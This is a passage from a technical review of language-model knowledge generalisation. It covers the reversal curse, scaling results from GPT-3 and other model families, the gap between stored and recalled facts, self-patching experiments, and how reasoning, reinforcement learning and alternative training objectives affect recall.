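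Even questions about an unrelated set of medical records made the rewritten stories more useful. Han and colleagues suggest that questions partly teach a model how to recall facts, a skill that carries over between subjects. Jang and colleagues similarly found that practice on currencies helps with capitals. Questions about the stories themselves helped more, presumably because they also repeated the facts.

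Han and colleagues also noticed that many rewritten documents differed in style but covered the same topics. They changed the instructions so that each new document had to help answer a particular question about the story. This made the content more varied, and accuracy then rose faster as the amount of text increased.

Size still made a difference. Han and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models and estimated how much generated text each would need to match a model that could look up passages from the stories. The 14-billion-parameter model would need about 102 times as much text as the original stories, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model about 813 times as much. The larger model, with about eight times as many parameters, would therefore need about an eighth as much text. Both figures are extrapolations, since the runs stopped at around fifty times the original text, but they suggest that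 a small model can make up for its size only with much more generated text.

For general language modelling, the best mixture of styles is less clear. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that rewriting training text only as frequently asked questions gave a higher loss than rewriting it in the other styles, at all ten proportions of rewritten text tested. Training on questions helps models recall facts, but it seems to be a poor substitute for training on a range of prose.

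### Quantity without the right examples

A larger collection of text brings more variety of some kinds and very little of others. Grammar is a clear example. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) studied nine grammatical patterns on which a small GPT-2 did worse than chance. For each pattern, they replaced 1% of the model's 100 million training tokens with generated text containing about 3,000 examples of it. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine patterns, but random generated text did not produce these gains.

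On one pattern, which involves reflexive pronouns such as "herself", the small model's accuracy rose from 37% to 79%, and about thirty examples were enough to bring it to 72%. Llama-3 70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores 50%, no better than guessing.

Renduchintala and Bhatia studied grammar rather than facts, and they did not try the same treatment on a large model. Accuracy on one pattern, in which a pronoun must refer to a distant noun instead of a nearer one, stayed below chance at every dose. Still, their results show how a failure can persist despite enormous increases in model size and data, and look like a basic limit, when the training text contains too few relevant examples.

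### Which kind of variety counts?

The reversal curse is hard to reconcile with this view. Berglund and colleagues trained models on many rewordings of each invented fact, all in the same order, and the models still failed when asked for the facts in reverse. Training on varied wordings of a fact therefore does not necessarily help a model generalise to the reverse order.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a model learns to do without a particular feature of the context when that feature changes in training and the answer stays the same. Rewording a biography without reordering it leaves the birth date before the birth city every time, so a model can keep using the date to predict the city. If the sentences are shuffled, the date no longer always comes first. Rewording a plain statement does little for list entries because the sentence still ends in "is". For Macondo, the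 useful change would be to pair the same child with a different description, because changing "who used to live in Chichester" to "who once lived in Chichester" would leave the town in every sentence.

The same reasoning applies to reversal. The shuffled biographies give the six facts in any order, but the person's full name always comes first, so the model never practises going from an attribute to a name. When Allen-Zhu and Li tested models on this in a companion study, the models scored virtually 0% whatever the prompt, even when they had stored the facts perfectly and had ample parameters.

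It is harder to explain why training on some facts in a new request form helps with other facts, while training on some facts in reverse does not. Berglund and colleagues included thirty facts in both orders in the training data and saw no benefit for the rest, whereas about ten facts in new request forms were enough to help Pythia-410M with list entries. One possible reason is that a new request form still gives the country before the capital, so the model can use a link it already has, while reversal may require it to store new facts differently.

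The celebrity experiment shows that training on some people can change how a model stores facts about others, but Allen-Zhu and Li used 100,000 celebrities, not thirty. Even so, GPT-4 has trouble naming celebrities when given their parents' names, which suggests that more examples may not be enough.

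## Do the failures shrink as models grow?

A fair answer requires tests that vary a model's size but not its training data, and few exist. On Macondo, Chiang and colleagues compared only GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL in this way. Berglund and colleagues ran a much better test of the reversal curse, fine-tuning four sizes of GPT-3 on the same invented facts. The largest had 500 times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better on reversed questions.

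### Four sizes of GPT-3

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent people, each with a description meant to fit nobody else. The uniqueness matters because swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid reversed statement, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out.

Thirty of the facts always put the name first, thirty always put the description first, and thirty appeared in both orders in separate documents. With 30 paraphrases of every fact in each order, the dataset came to 3,600 short documents. The researchers then asked about the one-way facts in ten wordings that the models had not seen. The 175-billion-parameter model gave these results, averaged over three fine-tuning runs:

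| What the model had to produce | Facts trained in that order | Facts trained only in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| The name, given the description | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| The description, given the name | 50.0% | 0.1% |

An answer counted only if it matched exactly. Descriptions are harder to match than names, which partly explains the 50% but not the right-hand column. A score of 0.1% is about one correct answer in 900, while picking one of thirty names at random would score 3.3%.

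Exact matching can miss partial learning, so the researchers also looked at log-likelihoods. For each name-first fact, they gave the model the description and compared the log-likelihood of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They did this for three runs at each model size.

| Parameters | Correct name (average) | Random name (average) | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
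| 350 million | −10.84 | −10.32 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.56 | −9.98 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.39 | −9.62 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −13.61 | −13.41 | 0.62 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of name were equally likely. By convention, researchers look for a value below 0.05, and none of the twelve runs produced one. The p-values in the table come from t-tests, and a second kind of test found no significant gap either. The 175-billion row is low only because both kinds of name came out near −19 in one of its runs. The other two runs look like those of the smaller models.

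In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. This probably means little, since every run used the same thirty facts and some names are more common than others. But the run closest to significance (p = 0.07) was among those 11, so its result was in the opposite direction from a hidden gain.

The reported gaps and p-values suggest that either of the two ordinary 175-billion-parameter runs would have reached significance only if the correct name had been roughly three to five times as likely as the random one. Tripling a chance of one in 50,000 would not help someone asking a question, but it would matter to the theory because it could be the start of improvement with scale. Thirty facts are too few to rule out such a gain with much confidence.

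The researchers searched for good training settings on the 350-million-parameter model and reused them for the others, so the larger models may not have trained as well as they could have. I would not put much weight on this, because the largest model still learned the facts well in the order it was trained on.

### Extra help, and reversed instructions

Berglund and colleagues admit that a negative result is hard to prove, since some untried set-up could always succeed. They tried several, including one with an enlarged dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts in each group and 100 paraphrases of each fact. A 350-million-parameter model trained on this dataset completed 99.9% of the description-first facts in the trained order and none in reverse. They did not train the largest model on the largest dataset, so they could not tell whether size and data might help together.

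Changing the model and the training method made no difference either. Llama-1 7B, an open model from Meta, failed after both ordinary fine-tuning and prompt tuning, which trains a set of input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

When the prompt included the fact and three worked examples, GPT-3 350M got at least 96% of these questions right, and the three larger models got all of them right.

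The researchers also compared Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions. One dataset put the question first ("Answer *question* with *answer*") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with *answer* when you see *question*"). Each covered 1,100 questions. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the plain question followed by its answer. In the test, the models had to answer the remaining 100.

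Models of every size scored above 80% after question-first training and below 7% after answer-first training. The low scores fluctuated between 0% and 7% as training went on. Even 7% is probably luck, because the invented answers suit their questions, so a model that repeats a plausible answer from its training will sometimes be right.

This experiment fixes two weaknesses of the GPT-3 experiment. Each model size had its own search for training settings, and the models saw 1,000 pairs in both orders, whereas GPT-3 had seen thirty facts. It is therefore hard to argue that the models merely lacked examples of reversed facts. The experiment's weakness is its narrow range of model sizes, since the largest was only about four times the size of the smallest.

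### What a flat curve can hide

Accuracy of 0% at every model size is weaker evidence than it looks. When a model always outputs its most likely token, a correct name doesn't improve accuracy until it is more likely than every alternative. Its probability could rise from one in 50,000 to one in 50 as models grew, and accuracy would stay at 0%, while the log-likelihood would rise from −10.8 to −3.9. GPT-3's log-likelihoods are therefore stronger evidence than its accuracy. The correct names' log-likelihoods stayed level with those of random names, so there was no large gain that accuracy failed to detect.

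However, results from four GPT-3 sizes don't rule out that the failure disappears above some larger size. The set of 3,600 documents was also fixed, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding parameters. Larger models might still succeed because they have also read more varied text.

### Rarely mentioned facts

Accuracy on rare facts also once seemed to barely improve with model size, which is a reason for caution here. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, first posted in December 2022, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) asked ten models 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a late version of GPT-3 scored 19%. The gap was wider across all the questions, where the 20-billion-parameter model scored 25% and GPT-3 scored 35%.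 The researchers concluded that size mostly helped with popular facts, and they did not expect models of any practical size to do well on the rest.

That forecast now looks too pessimistic. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions grouped into seven tiers by obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but the gain varied widely between tiers.

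| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

The curve is shallow at both ends because nearly every model gets the easiest facts right and hardly any gets the most obscure ones right. In a study that used only tier 7, model size would seem to barely matter.

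Every model scored near zero on tier 7 in an earlier version of the same benchmark, partly because it subtracted marks for wrong answers. Without the penalty, the typical model scores about 8% and the best score 22–28%, although Li warns that some of this is lucky guessing.

Li also found that newer open models did no better than older ones of the same size. For this kind of knowledge, then, the other changes in newer models seem to have added little, which helps answer the usual objection that newer models differ from older ones in more than size.

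The slopes probably overstate the benefit of size, though, because Li dropped questions on which larger models might do worse. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing ability and removed the roughly 15% that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used a test without that filter. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the score, which runs from 0 to 1, with an S-shaped curve:

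score = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. By this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters offsets a roughly 1,600-fold drop in the number of works on a topic. The formula accounts for only 60% of the variation, and the models differed in training data as well as size.

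The formula shows how real improvement can look flat in smaller models. For the rarest topic in the test, preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, the curve gives scores of 0.006, 0.013, 0.036 and 0.24 at the four GPT-3 sizes. These scores are calculated from the curve, not measured on GPT-3, but a researcher who stopped at 6.7 billion parameters and checked thirty answers could easily have called the trend flat. If reversal follows a curve of this shape, the rise must begin at a larger model size, because GPT-3 175B still scored zero.

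Further progress on rare topics seems to require much larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on both.

A model may also know a fact without being able to use it outside its training context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately by asking models for a fact with the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, then asking about it again without that text. The share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 failed to produce even with the text fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. But a growing fraction of the remaining errors involved facts that the model could produce with the text and not reliably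 without it.

Some of that growth is automatic, because a model can't lose a fact outside its original context unless it can produce the fact in that context. Still, this is the closest thing to a Macondo test on real facts at several model sizes, and size clearly helped more with learning the facts than with generalising from them. Reversed questions are also harder than direct ones for much stronger models. When GPT-5 had to respond without reasoning first, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could produce from the original text.

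### Where larger models do worse

Kukreja and colleagues studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a token merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, even when it is irrelevant. They put a short text before an unfinished sentence, as in "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", and measured how much the inserted word's logit (its score before softmax) increased. They fitted a power law, a · N^b, to the increase, where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means the effect weakens as models grow.

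| Text before the sentence | Example | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Related fact | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Unrelated fact | "The water is warm." | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | +0.22 | +0.16 |

In the Cerebras-GPT family, a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the boost that a false claim gives to the false answer, but increases the boost to a random word by about two thirds. From the smallest model (111 million parameters) to the largest (13 billion), the boost to the false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost to the random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A boost of 1.97 multiplies the random word's odds against an unaffected word by about seven.

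The larger Cerebras-GPT models trained on more text, so that family alone can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of data. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, which isolates the effect of parameters, and they show the same pattern.

This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models give more wrong answers. They start with a higher score for the correct answer, so a random word's score has to rise further to overtake it. The irrelevant text was also in the prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' test, rather than in the training data. The finding is still evidence against the idea that models get steadily better at ignoring irrelevant detail as they grow.

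Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found a similar bias towards related words. They checked whether 35 pretrained models gave a higher probability to an unlikely sentence (an explorer gives a car a parking ticket) than to an impossible one (a brake gives a car a parking ticket). In the hardest version, where only the impossible sentence used a word related to the rest, every model did no better than chance. Smaller models often beat larger ones. The models came from many families with different training data, so this is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count, but the results don't show steady improvement with size.

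### The same instability on harder tasks

All these comparisons treat a model of a given size as having one fixed level of ability. Wen, Wu and colleagues cast doubt on that in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026). They tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from two open families, OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion.

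In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and ends with the unsolved problem 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern will answer 4. OLMo3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly. The researchers reported probabilities as well as accuracy to check that the swings did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

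Larger models did better on any given task. When the examples in the prompt swapped the labels on positive and negative film reviews, the small models never scored above 50% on one set of reviews, while the large models often followed the new labels. But the large models showed the same swings on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow solutions compete for a limited number of parameters, and that the most recent stretch of training text determines which kind the model uses. In a small trial, choosing that text deliberately steadied the 32-billion-parameter model.

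The swings also appeared after fine-tuning, in a hidden-city task like the one Treutlein and colleagues used. A larger model might therefore score higher or lower than a smaller one because its pretraining happened to stop at a good or bad moment. Berglund and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning three times at each size, but this would not reveal the effect, since every repeat starts from the same pretrained model.

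### The comparisons side by side

In the best-controlled tests, adding parameters alone does not improve performance on reversal, which is consistent with the view that next-token training sets a hard limit. That view fits less well with the results on unfamiliar questions about familiar facts, where Liu and colleagues saw the gap close in two model families. Nobody has tested over-specification itself across a range of model sizes close to that of the GPT-3 experiment.

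| Study | Sizes | Held fixed | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues, invented people | GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion | Fine-tuning data and settings | None on reversed facts |
| Berglund and colleagues, instructions | Llama-1, 7 to 30 billion | Fine-tuning data | None on reversed instructions |
| Mallen and colleagues | 1.3 billion to GPT-3 | Questions | Slight gain on rare facts |
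| Li | 135 million to 1.6 trillion | Questions | Steady gain, smallest on the most obscure facts |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 405 billion | Topics and prompt | S-shaped rise |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion | Model family and questions | More facts learned, with a growing share of errors outside the original context |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million to 12 billion | Pretraining data | Less pull from false claims, more from random words |
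| Michaelov and colleagues | 35 models | Sentences | Smaller models often better |
| Wen and colleagues | OLMo3, 7 and 32 billion; Apertus, 8 and 70 billion | Model family and tests | Same instability, on harder tasks |

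## Is the knowledge missing, or stored and out of reach?

A model that cannot name Sal Gougis's child may never have stored the name, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it when asked a short question. Missing facts require more parameters or more training text, but if the facts are already in the weights, a better prompt, some reasoning before the answer or a little further training might be enough, without a larger model.

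Nobody can look up a fact in a network's weights, so Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if a model usually produces it when given the Wikipedia text that originally preceded it. They count it as known only if the model also usually answers four separate questions about it, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rarity mattered much more for recall than for encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

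These figures depend on what counts as encoded. Suppose a network links Montgomery to "Sal Gougis" and "Chichester" together, but to neither alone. It would pass the encoding test, because the original text contains both. The test therefore counts an over-specified fact as stored, even if there is no link from the name alone for a better prompt to retrieve. Wikipedia is also an unusually well-covered source. For much more obscure facts, like those in Li's hardest tier, missing knowledge is still the more likely explanation.

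### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied facts that models had definitely learned. They fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on samples of 1,000 facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models could answer at most about 6% of questions about these facts before fine-tuning and at least 97% afterwards.

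The test questions combined two trained facts. For example, the model learns that the gene or protein expressed in the embryo is IGFBP3, and that the drug targeting IGFBP3 is mecasermin. It must then name the drug that targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. Accuracy on such questions was only 5% to 18%. Dai and colleagues call this the Knowing–Using Gap.

The models did much better, scoring 77% to 98%, when asked for something that two facts had in common, such as a protein that carries two given drugs. Each fact's training question already had that same answer, so the model did not have to use one fact to find another.

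Extra parameters helped a little. On the biomedical data, Qwen2.5 scored 7.8% with 1.5 billion parameters and 12.4% with 7 billion, while the LLaMA models scored 10.2% with 1 billion and 18.2% with 8 billion. Training on more facts did not help. With training sets of 100 to 10,000 facts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model memorised nearly everything but stayed below 20% on the two-step questions.

Dai and colleagues also trained models on only the facts behind one question at a time. With LoRA, models could answer about a third of the two-step questions by the end of training. In the successful runs, the model became able to answer about five or six passes through the data after it had memorised the facts. Updating all the weights raised the share to about 60% for two Qwen models but made no real difference for two LLaMA models.

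### Copying a state from one layer to another

To find out whether the failing models held the information they needed, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching. A language model passes the vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it. Self-patching moves one of these vectors to a different height in the stack:

1. Run the two-step question through the fine-tuned model and save the vectors for the starting item ("embryo" in the example) at every layer.
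2. Run the same question again, but at one layer replace the vectors for "embryo" with those saved from another layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The method adds no outside facts, because every vector comes from the model's own processing of the question. The table shows the percentage of biomedical two-step questions that the Qwen2.5 models answered correctly.

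| Parameters | No help | Written steps | Vector from an unrelated question | Self-patching, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| 7 billion | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

Copying worked best when it took vectors from early or late layers and put them into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in early and late layers, while the middle layers combine facts. Information that appears only in a late layer arrives after the layers that need it have run. Once the model can recite the facts, the training loss is close to zero, so gradient descent does little to move the information to a more useful layer. This would also fit Johnston and colleagues' finding that models seem to need two copies of a fact to answer two-step questions.

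No one could obtain the self-patching scores in practice, because a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and finding that pair requires knowing the answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 28 layers and so 784 pairs, any of which could give the right answer by chance. The control with unrelated vectors is meant to measure this, but it only moves a vector into the same layer of another question, so it has 28 chances instead of 784. It therefore probably understates how often a random disturbance would produce the right answer.

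Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Successful pairs clustered in the same parts of the network, and largely the same pairs worked when Dai and colleagues took the vectors from the single-fact training question instead (a correlation of 0.80). The model seems to store a good share of the facts in a form it could use, though the exact share is uncertain.

Dai and colleagues then turned the explanation into a training method that does not need to know the answers to the test questions. While the model learns the single facts, an extra penalty pulls the vector halfway up the stack towards the one three-quarters of the way up:

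loss = usual loss + λ · ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_middle and h_late are the two vectors for the starting item, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for the smallest Qwen model and from 9.6% to 18.7% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Two LLaMA models improved much less, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. Recall of the trained facts stayed at about 98%. The method therefore improves access without adding parameters or facts, but all four models still get more than four-fifths of the two-step questions wrong.

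Asking the 7-billion-parameter model to write out the two steps worked better than this and needed no retraining. The benefit of writing out the steps also grew with size, from about 5 points for the smallest Qwen model to 27 for the largest, so extra parameters helped much more when the models could write down the intermediate fact.

### Recognising an answer without producing it

People often recognise a name they could not recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested whether language models can also recognise facts they fail to recall. They fine-tuned eight models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, then asked each model to name the cure, confirm the correct one and reject a wrong one.

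Models in every family learned to judge answers before they could produce them, and more training usually closed the gap. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on real basketball results. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

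Recognising the right answer doesn't prove that a model has stored it. A model that remembers only who won a game, or roughly how many points the teams scored, can reject many wrong scores without having stored the right one. Davidson and colleagues also changed the answers to their invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well. Accepting an answer may therefore show only that the subject and the answer appeared together in the model's training data.

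### Reversed facts with both names in the prompt

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, the reversal curse looked much less severe when models answered multiple-choice questions. The paper tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained on facts that put the name first and described the same kind of invented people that Berglund and colleagues used. The models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% when asked openly for the name that matched a description, but between 65% and 78% when choosing from four names, where guessing would score 25%.

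Facts that put the description first gave the opposite result. The models scored 85% to 94% when producing the name from the description, but picked the right name from four options only 22% to 31% of the time. Extending the training from 3 passes to 20 did not help. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss facts that a model has stored.

The paper's explanation is that models begin their recall from names. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, they started with a name at least 70% of the time. This works well for name-first facts, because the model can recall the description that followed each of the four names in training and check which one matches. For description-first facts, the model would have to go from name to description, which training never covered. Names and descriptions appear together just as often in description-first facts, yet the models do no better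 than guessing on them, which suggests that they aren't simply choosing the name they have most often seen near the description.

So a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the original link, by trying it on each candidate. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions in this format were no harder than direct ones for any of their 13 models, and were easier for nine. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it, but the results are equally consistent with the models having the link in only one direction and trying it on each of the four options.

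### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Modern models can produce their own candidates and clues by writing out their reasoning before they answer. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning let the strongest models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning therefore seems mostly to help models recall facts they have already encoded. It raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

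It is not obvious why reasoning helps with questions such as where a band played its first concert, which have no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off. They let each model try a question up to 100 times and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. Every model solved more questions with reasoning on, in some cases nearly twice as many, so extra attempts without reasoning were a poor substitute for it.

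Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Beyond some point, adding more filler made the results worse, and filler never matched real reasoning.

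The rest of the benefit comes from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after listing the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement.

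The model may be rebuilding something like the context in which it learned the fact, much as Zhou and colleagues did by restoring the original lead-in. This could be tested on Macondo by having a model first write down where Sal Gougis used to live. It might then name Montgomery more reliably, because it would have restored the missing detail itself.

A model that reconstructs the context wrongly may reach a wrong answer as a result. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because difficult questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

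Models do not always use reasoning well to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall of share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. One likely reason is that recalling related facts does not help a model recall a particular lottery number. The name of a private person's child is almost as arbitrary, so reasoning may help less with a fact like Montgomery's parentage than with the kings of Nepal.

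Gekhman and colleagues also found that reasoning brought smaller relative gains to the more capable models, which suggests that those models recall more facts without reasoning. This is mildly encouraging evidence that scaling up helps, but it comes from three models in two families.

### Making rare correct answers reliable

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model answers immediately. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had models generate several short answers to each question and used a second model to mark them right or wrong. Training then made the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The researchers removed test questions about facts covered by the training questions, so the training could not have taught the answers directly.

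Accuracy rose by about 27% of its starting value, averaged over three models and four sets of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers raised it much less. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.4 | 34.1 |
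| 14 billion | 25.2 | 41.9 |
| 32 billion | 27.9 | 42.1 |
| 72 billion | 34.6 | 49.6 |

After this training, the smallest model was nearly as accurate as the 72-billion-parameter model without it, and the 14-billion-parameter model was well ahead of both. But the largest model gained about as much from the training as the others did. At these sizes, adding parameters raised the starting score but didn't reduce how many points better access could add.

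Yang and colleagues argue that the training mainly makes existing answers easier to reach. They sampled 128 answers to each question before training and looked at the questions the model had got wrong. When the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, training corrected the model about 52% of the time. When it had never appeared, training still did so 6–13% of the time. The trained models' advantage also narrowed as the number of attempts rose to 256, because the untrained models had by then found many of the same answers.

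The most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. The model occasionally gave a correct answer during training, and the reward then made that answer more common. This fails when correct answers are too rare. Training brought no real gain on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions where the models started at 4% to 5% accuracy.

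Macondo and the reversal curse also differ on this measure. GPT-2 XL typically gave the correct child's name in a five-child family a probability of 2.7%, so that name should appear about three times in 128 samples. GPT-3 typically gave the correct reversed name a probability of about 1 in 50,000, which leaves about a 0.3% chance of it appearing even once in 128 samples. Reinforcement learning would therefore have some correct answers to reward in Macondo but almost none in the reversal test. The comparison is rough because it uses averages, and it assumes that fine-tuned facts respond to reinforcement learning as pretrained ones do.

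### Better recall or better presentation?

Some apparent recall failures are failures to answer in the expected form. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and tested it on general trivia. Its score on open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed. In a sample of 300 newly wrong answers, 77.3% had the wrong format or were too wordy for the exact-match marking. Adding four worked examples to the prompt corrected 90% of these 300 answers.

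The way answers were presented may also explain part of Yang and colleagues' improvement, although their marker accepted different wordings. In a check of 200 answers, it agreed with human markers on 89% of those given before training and 95% of those given afterwards. Every disagreement was a correct answer that it had marked wrong, so several points of the measured gain could come from answers that were easier to mark.

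It is also unclear how well the improvement carries over to other kinds of question. Yang and colleagues found gains when they trained on one set of questions and tested on another, except where SimpleQA was involved. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the same method with incomplete background facts in the prompt. Training on two-step questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four other datasets only from 27.6% to 27.9%.

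Their own method rewards a model for writing down linking facts that help a second model answer, and then trains the first model to reason to the answer by itself. Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.9% with this method, compared with 29.7% when it reasoned without this training. However, RECITE, an existing prompting method that needs no training, reached 38.2%, so prompting alone gave this model most of the benefit.

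### When no request brings the fact out

Failing to find a fact by sampling does not prove that the model lacks it. After training on other facts, the model reliably gave some answers that had never appeared in Yang and colleagues' 128 samples, which would be hard to explain if it had stored nothing about those answers. A few may have been better guesses, though, since many questions have only a handful of plausible answers.

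Successful interventions can also mislead, because trying enough internal changes can produce the right answer by accident. One fixed change that works for many facts is more convincing than a separate change chosen for each. By that standard, the context-state experiments by Jang and colleagues are stronger evidence of storage than self-patching, because even a state taken from a question about a different country worked.

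None of these methods supplies a fact the model never learned. If no prompt, reasoning or further training gets the model to produce an answer, whether the answer is stored makes no practical difference, and more training text or a larger model may be the only remedy.

Reversed facts can fall between missing and stored. GPT-3 seems to lack the reversed link for Berglund and colleagues' invented people, but a model could still find the answer by listing possible names and checking each one. This is practical for thirty invented people or a few hundred film stars, but it would rarely work for a private person whose name the model is unlikely to list.

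## Does changing the training objective remove the failure?

Researchers can test whether next-token training contributes to the failure by training the same model on the same facts with a different objective. If the failure goes away, the objective matters. They can also keep next-token training and make a small change to the data. If that removes the failure, the model can generalise under next-token training. Both changes can work, because an objective can make a kind of generalisation unlikely without making it impossible. Nearly all of these experiments concern the reversal curse, not over-specification.

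### The same models with a different objective

The cleanest comparison comes from *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, which used GLM, a family of models that can be trained with either next-token prediction or blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model fills in a missing stretch of text using the text on both sides. When the blank falls on Daphne Barrington's name, the model has to predict the name from the film.

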